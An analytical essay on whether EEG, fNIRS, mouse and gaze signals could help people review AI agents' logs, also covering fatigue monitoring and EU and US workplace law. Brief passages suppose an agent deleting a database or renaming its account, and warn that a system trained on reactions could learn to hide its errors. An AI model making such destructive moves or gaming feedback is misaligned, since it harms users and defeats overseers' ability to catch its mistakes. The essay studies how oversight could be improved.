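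Jiang also suggests that evolution has matched the speed of thought to the speed of the body. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, but the frequencies of their rhythms have changed little, perhaps because muscles still work at similar speeds. This makes it less likely that intentions form hundreds of times faster than people can act on them. It doesn't rule out a smaller difference, such as a factor of two or three.

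### Where a decoder could help more

**Faster intervention.** The speedup formula counts reviews per hour, but a single second can matter more when an agent is about to delete a database. A decoder that detected a reviewer's intention to stop the agent before their finger moved might save a fraction of a second. That would help with a moving robot, but most software can wait for approval before doing anything irreversible. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues keeps a list of things the agent must never delete, which works even when nobody is watching. The developers in that study rarely watched their agents live.

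Suppose a technician repairing a machine needs 10 seconds to judge each step an AI assistant proposes, and another 20 to put down the tools and reach a keyboard. A hands-free answer that took one second would cut the total from 30 seconds to 11, making each review about 2.7 times as fast. A voice command would save the same time, so a neural decoder would be worthwhile only where the technician could not speak or the microphone could not pick up the words. The decoder would also have to work while the technician moved around, which rules out today's MEG scanners and adds muscle noise to EEG.

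The gain could be much larger for a disabled reviewer who can neither type nor speak. If such a reviewer writes at five words per minute, a 300-word correction takes an hour, and the whole review takes 65 minutes. The fastest flickering EEG keyboards produce about 12 words per minute, which would cut the review to 30 minutes, a 2.2-fold speedup, not counting time spent fixing typing errors. Zheng and Meister point out that most paralysed people can speak and could dictate instead. For those who can't, a decoder might make it possible to work as a reviewer. The effect on the total amount of oversight would be small because few reviewers would benefit.

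Jiang notes that the measurements behind the 10-bit estimate all come from people using their bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that never reaches the mouth or hands. But the neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

Even a much faster decoder would have a limited effect on review. If it conveyed thoughts without errors at four times the speed of speech, the 300-word correction would take 28 seconds. The reviewer would complete 1.83 times as many reviews as with typing, or 1.49 times as many as with dictation, not counting any time spent on confirmation. For the reviewer who reads for 10 minutes and reports for 30 seconds, the speedup still could not exceed a factor of 1.05.

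Implants would provide the first good test because they record the clearest signal. If someone with an implant composed new messages faster than people normally speak, that would greatly strengthen the case for a hidden, faster stream. The speech implant by Metzger and colleagues reached only about half the speed of ordinary conversation.

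## Testing whether a reviewer's brain signals add to their stated judgment

Passive decoding reads a reviewer's reaction without asking for it. It can help by catching errors that the reviewer doesn't report, or by supplying the same judgment as a key press with less effort from the reviewer.

To test whether it catches extra errors, researchers need to know three things about each item: whether it contains an error (E), what the reviewer reported (R) and what the brain signal showed (Z). The signal adds something only if

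$$I(E;Z \mid R) > 0$$

which means that Z still carries information about E once R is known. Suppose a reviewer approves 100 log entries, five of which contain errors, and a decoder flags 20 of the 100. If the flagged entries include one error, the decoder has added nothing, because 20 entries picked at random would also include one on average. If they include four, it has found errors that the reviewer let through. A decoder's overall accuracy can't settle the matter, since most of it may come from errors the reviewer reported anyway.

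### EEG responses to AI errors

The most relevant experiment used sentences written by an AI model. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people a photograph for six seconds and then a sentence describing it, one word at a time. Participants pressed a key to say whether the sentence matched the photograph. Each person judged 120 sentences, half of which contained a hallucination (a false statement by the model), such as the wrong number of objects. Participants were right 84% of the time.

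When participants caught a hallucination, the false word produced a larger EEG response than accurate words did. The difference began within about a tenth of a second, when the response reflects attention, and continued past half a second, when people recheck what they have read. When participants missed a hallucination, their responses did not differ significantly from those to accurate words at any time or in any region of the scalp. The study had enough participants to detect only medium or large differences, so a small one could still exist.

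Zhu and colleagues then trained three kinds of classifier to detect hallucinations from the EEG. They report the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The ranges cover all three classifiers, tested on people in the training data and on new people.

| Comparison | AUC for single words | AUC for whole sentences |
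|---|---|---|
| Caught errors and accurate text | 0.80–0.94 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Missed errors and accurate text | 0.49–0.53 | 0.49–0.57 |
| Caught errors and missed errors | 0.46–0.55 | 0.47–0.51 |

The scores for missed errors matter most for oversight. When participants caught an error, they also pressed the key, so the EEG repeated information the computer already had. An alarm would have been valuable when they missed an error and approved a false sentence, but the classifiers did little better than guessing on those sentences.

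This is good evidence against a strong hidden signal but weak evidence against a faint one. Participants caught 86–91% of hallucinations, depending on the type, so each person missed only about seven. That seems to have been too few, because the classifier couldn't separate caught errors from missed ones. If missed errors looked exactly like accurate text in the EEG, a classifier that separates caught errors from accurate text should also separate caught errors from missed ones.

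Zhu and colleagues suggest that the brain may register a conflict in meaning even when the person doesn't notice it. Their reason is that the response at around 400 milliseconds did not differ significantly between caught and missed errors. But the response also did not differ significantly between missed errors and accurate words, so these results support the opposite conclusion equally well.

The reading conditions also made decoding easier than it would be with a real log. Each word stayed on the screen for 750 milliseconds. At a normal reading speed of four words a second, the brain's response to one word would overlap with its responses to the next two.

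### Decoding satisfaction with an AI's output

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to decode a person's verdict instead of a reaction to a single word. Ten people each looked at 130 AI-generated pictures with their prompts and rated each picture "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" twice in a row. The researchers excluded trials where the two ratings disagreed. On the remaining trials, their best decoder predicted the rating with 80.7% accuracy from two seconds of EEG that ended just before the key press.

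By Wolpaw's formula for two options, that accuracy conveys

$$1 + 0.807\log_2 0.807 + 0.193\log_2 0.193 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

per judgment. The key press had already given the answer. The true figure for everyday use would probably be lower than 0.29, because the excluded trials were the ones on which people wavered. Those are also the cases in which an overseer would most like a second source of information.

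The experiment can't show whether EEG adds to stated judgment, because the stated judgment was the label. The researchers also used the time of the key press to choose which two seconds to decode, so without a key press, they would need another way to choose them.

Zhang and colleagues then built a working loop. When the decoder's output was "unsatisfied", an AI model criticised the picture, rewrote the prompt and generated another. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of pictures that satisfied users rose from 65% to 92%. However, the baseline was the first picture generated, and a model that inspects its own picture and rewrites the prompt might improve on that without any brain signal. A fairer baseline would have triggered the same number of rewrites at random or by a key press.

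The decoder also doesn't save time compared with a key. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, fitting the equipment and giving instructions took 30 minutes. If a key press takes one second, a reviewer who spent 30 minutes on setup each day would have to avoid 1,800 key presses to recover the time, but someone who takes ten and a half minutes to review a log presses the key only about 46 times a day. Zhang and colleagues designed their interface for people who cannot speak or type, and for them even 0.29 bits could be worth the trouble.

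### Predicting which decisions are wrong

A better test labels each decision by whether it was right. In *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) did this with 23 people who watched a landscape from a drone's viewpoint and pressed a button to classify objects as targets or non-targets. They were right 94% of the time in daylight and 78% in poor light. A decoder trained on other participants used the EEG from before each button press to predict whether the decision would be correct.

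In poor light the decoder was right 61.4% of the time, which Baker and colleagues compare with a chance level of 50%. But a program that always predicted "correct" would have been right 78% of the time. The decoder identified 65% of the correct decisions and 46% of the wrong ones, an average of 56%. In daylight, with few mistakes to train on, it identified 12% of the wrong decisions.

Participants also stated how confident they were, which is easier to collect than EEG. Baker and colleagues simulated teams by combining different people's recorded decisions, then used either EEG or stated confidence to settle votes that were tied or nearly tied. For teams of 16 in poor light, EEG settled 88% of these votes correctly and stated confidence 99%. For teams of eight in daylight, stated confidence settled 94% correctly, while EEG settled about 90% incorrectly. The study did not test EEG and confidence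 together, so it does not show whether adding EEG would have improved on confidence alone.

Baker and colleagues argue that EEG has a different advantage, which is that it is available before the person answers. That could matter to a drone crew with two seconds to act, but someone reviewing a log can usually take another second to press a key for "sure" or "unsure".

### Why most alarms would be false

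Errors are much rarer in ordinary work than in these experiments. Two rates describe an alarm: its sensitivity, the share of errors that set it off, and its specificity, the share of clean items that don't. Suppose both are 80%, roughly the accuracy of the satisfaction decoder, and 1% of items contain an error. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.008}{0.206} \approx 3.9\%$$

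In 10,000 items, the alarm would go off for 80 of the 100 errors and for 1,980 of the 9,900 clean items, so about 4% of alarms would flag actual errors. The table shows how this share changes with the error rate and the decoder's quality.

| Sensitivity and specificity | 1% of items have errors | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 3.9% | 31% | 80% |
| 95% and 95% | 16% | 68% | 95% |
| 80% and 99% | 45% | 90% | 99% |

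Half of the sentences in the hallucination study contained errors, so its conditions match the last column. A decoder that seems reliable there could raise too many false alarms in an office. Researchers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but the decoder will then miss more errors.

The calculation also overstates the decoder's benefit, because it counts errors that the reviewer would have reported without help. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 of the 100 errors and approves the other 9,920 items, 20 of which are faulty. If the decoder responds only to errors the reviewer has noticed, it treats those 20 like clean items and flags four of them by chance, along with 1,980 clean ones. Four in 1,984 is 0.2%, the same as the share of errors among all the approved items, so the reviewer would do as well by rechecking approved items at random.

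If the decoder did detect missed errors with 80% sensitivity, it would flag 16 of the 20. The reviewer would then recheck about 125 items for each error found, which would take roughly an hour at 30 seconds an item. An organisation might spend that time on agents that control a power grid, but probably not on agents that format spreadsheets.

### Combining several reviewers

Several reviewers could make the alarm far more specific. Suppose five people with 80% decoders read every item, and the alarm goes off only when at least four decoders detect an error. If the decoders make mistakes independently, the chance of an alarm is

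$$5q^4(1-q) + q^5$$

where q is 0.8 for a faulty item and 0.2 for a clean one. That comes to 74% for faulty items and 0.7% for clean ones. In 10,000 items with 100 errors, the group would catch 74 errors and raise 67 false alarms, so 53% of the alarms would be real.

The improvement comes from having five opinions, not from the caps, and it requires five times as much reading. If the reviewers' stated verdicts were as accurate and independent as the decoders' outputs, combining them by the same rule would work just as well. In simulations by Baker and colleagues, a simple majority vote of 16 people without brain data was right 94–99% of the time across all the trials.

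The independence assumption is doubtful because some errors look harmless to everyone, such as the later messages of the agent that had renamed its own account after a colleague. Suppose 20 of the 100 errors are of this kind. Every reviewer's brain responds to them as it would to a clean item, so q is 0.2, and the chance that at least four of five decoders flag a given one is 0.7%. The group would probably miss all 20, whereas a single decoder would flag about four of them by chance. Adding similar reviewers therefore makes the errors they all overlook harder to find.

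The drone experiment shows some of this dependence. Votes were much closer on targets than on non-targets, and people generally found targets harder to recognise. A reviewer with different expertise, or one who checks the agent's records instead of its own account of what it did, would probably help more than a fifth person reading the same log in the same way.

### Brain signals as feedback for training

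A learning algorithm can tolerate more false alarms than a reviewer can, because it averages over thousands of actions. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) argues for giving EEG signals to such an algorithm because explicit ratings convey little information and come after the event, while passive signals require no extra effort. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which the EEG response to a cursor's movement grew in proportion to how far the movement violated the person's expectations. A graded response like this could give a learning algorithm more information than a yes or no.

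Most work of this kind uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. A robot arm that earns a reward only when it delivers an object may try for a long time before it earns one. Someone watching could react to every bad movement, but pressing a button each time would be tiring.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used error-related potentials to fill in the missing feedback. After each action, a decoder estimates the probability $p_t$ that an observer perceived an error. The program adds this estimate to the ordinary reward from the task:

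$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p_t)$$

The weight α sets how much the brain signal affects an action's score. With α at 0.3, the score falls by 0.09 if the decoder's estimated probability of error is 80%, rises by 0.09 if it is 20%, and stays the same if it is 50%.

Kim and colleagues trained a simulated arm to carry an object past obstacles. The table shows the average success rate and spread for each weight.

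| Weight of the brain signal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 |

The best weight raised the success rate by 0.15, but the spreads are more than twice that gain. The researchers also picked the best weight by comparing the results, which tends to exaggerate its benefit. At the highest weight, the arm did worse than with no brain signal but had the fewest collisions on average. A strong, noisy error signal may have made it too cautious to finish the task.

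In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis on a similar task, Kim (2025) found the opposite pattern, with the highest of the weights 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 working best. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with EEG feedback, compared with 54% with a detailed hand-designed reward and 0% with the sparse reward alone. Together, the two results give little guidance on setting the weight for a new task.

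Nobody watched the simulated arm in either study. The EEG came from a public dataset of 12 people watching a different robot, and a program replayed it during training. A replayed recording can carry information about the arm's latest movement only if the program matches recordings of people seeing errors with the arm's bad movements, so it must already have some way to recognise those movements. The experiments are therefore useful evidence that an algorithm can learn from a signal as noisy as decoded EEG, but not that a person supplied a judgment the computer lacked.

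The fNIRS work has a similar limitation. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 25 people who wore a headband over the forehead as they watched or controlled a simulated robot and two simple games. The decoders distinguished good play from bad with an average F1 score of 67%, where guessing would score 50%. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are real. On people not in the training data, the scores were 44–54%, close to guessing. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the new person's data raised them to 52–57%.

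A follow-up study, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), ran a learning algorithm on the robot recordings after the sessions were over. The researchers tried the decoded signal at three points in the algorithm. Using it to adjust the estimated long-term value of each action helped most. Using it to choose which past experiences to reuse in training helped a little, and adding it to the reward made no difference. The gains shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, which suggests that the gains came from the decoded signal.

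But the labels for training the decoder measured how well the robot acted, not what participants thought of it. While people watched, the software deliberately made about half of the robot's actions bad, so the right answers were already known. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged the robot differently, and they have not yet compared the method with other kinds of human feedback, such as pressing a button. Overseers most need human judgment on tasks where no program can supply the right answer.

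A test should also compare brain signals with cheaper passive signals. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze as online workers compared pairs of chatbot answers. Models given only the text predicted which answer a worker preferred about 55% of the time. A model that also used the mouse and gaze data reached 64%, and most of the improvement came from the mouse data.

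Chang and colleagues then used these predictions to train eight small language models. Training on predictions from computer mouse data and text improved the models' answers by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.11 for training on the workers' stated preferences. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a passive signal can be more useful than the stated judgment, and the signal came from ordinary office equipment. The evidence is tentative because an AI model scored the answers and the two training methods differed. The mouse-based method gave more weight to confident predictions, while the stated preferences came with no measure of confidence.

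Training an AI system on people's passive reactions carries a risk that the robot experiments don't address. If errors that people miss produce no detectable response, a convincing error earns the same reward as a correct answer, while an obvious error earns a penalty. The system could learn to make its errors harder to notice. Ordinary ratings have the same flaw, and adding a brain signal that also depends on people noticing the error would not remove it.

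### Monitoring fatigue and attention

Passive decoding may work better for monitoring the reviewer than for finding errors. Tiredness develops over minutes or hours, so a decoder can average a long recording, and even fNIRS, which measures a slow blood response, is fast enough. Tiredness is also far more common than errors. If a reviewer is tired 30% of the time, 63% of the alarms from a monitor with 80% sensitivity and specificity would be correct, and a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary break.

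Boredom is a plausible problem for people who oversee AI. In the fNIRS study, participants described watching the game-playing agents as "boring", although each task lasted no more than five minutes.

The possible benefit is larger than for an error alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer catches 90% of errors when rested and 70% when tired, and is tired for 30% of the shift. The average is 84%. If a monitor detected 80% of the tired periods, and a break restored the reviewer completely, the average would rise to 89%. Scheduled breaks could provide much of the same benefit without a cap, so the monitor should get credit only for what well-timed breaks add over scheduled ones. None of these experiments measured that difference. Zhang and colleagues scheduled a rest of about three minutes between 12-minute blocks for their own participants, who rated their attentiveness at 4.07 out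 of 5 on average.

Eye tracking can show whether the reviewer looked at the relevant line, which EEG alone can't do. Some of the workers in the study by Chang and colleagues barely read the answers they were judging. A webcam could reveal that a reviewer approved a log without scrolling to the command that deleted the backups, and software could then prompt them to go back. Eye tracking can't show whether the reviewer understood the line, though, so it would miss someone who read every word while thinking about something else.

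An organisation could test reviewers' performance directly by adding known faults to its agents' logs. Airport security systems already test screeners this way, by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans. If a reviewer who usually catches 18 of 20 planted faults catches only 12 one afternoon, the organisation knows that something is wrong, whether the cause is tiredness, boredom or an unfamiliar type of log. The method needs no sensors, and it keeps errors from becoming so rare that reviewers stop expecting them.

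AI assistance can check for errors directly. Zhu and colleagues compared their EEG classifier with four automatic methods of detecting hallucinations, such as asking the model again and checking whether its answers agree. The automatic methods had AUCs of 0.85–0.89, and the EEG classifier had an AUC of 0.93. But the researchers attribute part of this lead to averaging the responses of 27 people, which is a lot of labor to check one sentence. The automatic methods need no reader. More importantly, their mistakes don't depend on what the reviewer noticed, so they might catch errors the reviewer missed. They can still miss an error for the same reason the AI system made it, especially if both use the same model.

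### Consent and legal limits at work

Recordings made to detect tiredness may reveal other things about a person, and better decoders may later extract more. Zhang and colleagues call for encryption, informed consent and safeguards against decoding private thoughts or feelings without permission. Freely given consent is hard to guarantee at work because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. European data protection regulators therefore consider employees' consent unlikely to be free, so an employer in the EU would usually need another legal basis for collecting brain data.

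Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The act's preamble lists satisfaction as an emotion but excludes physical states such as fatigue. An EU employer therefore probably could not use a satisfaction decoder on its reviewers, but a fatigue monitor might be lawful if it also met data protection rules. A decoder of error-related potentials is harder to classify because noticing a mistake is not obviously an emotion, though labeling the decoder's output "unease" would make it look much more like an emotion.

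American law is less uniform. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws protect. Of the two, only California's law covers people acting as employees, and it regulates what employers do with the data without banning them from collecting it. Signals recorded with cheaper equipment, such as mouse and eye movements, may receive less protection, although they are easier to collect without anyone noticing. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track these movements without consent.

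Monitoring could also weaken the oversight it is meant to support. A manager with access to the recordings might question a reviewer who felt doubt but approved an item, or one who often seems tired. Reviewers might then be less willing to admit uncertainty, which would make their stated confidence less informative, and stated confidence was the most useful signal in the drone experiment. A fatigue monitor could avoid much of this by processing the signal on the reviewer's device, deleting the recording and showing the alert only to the reviewer.
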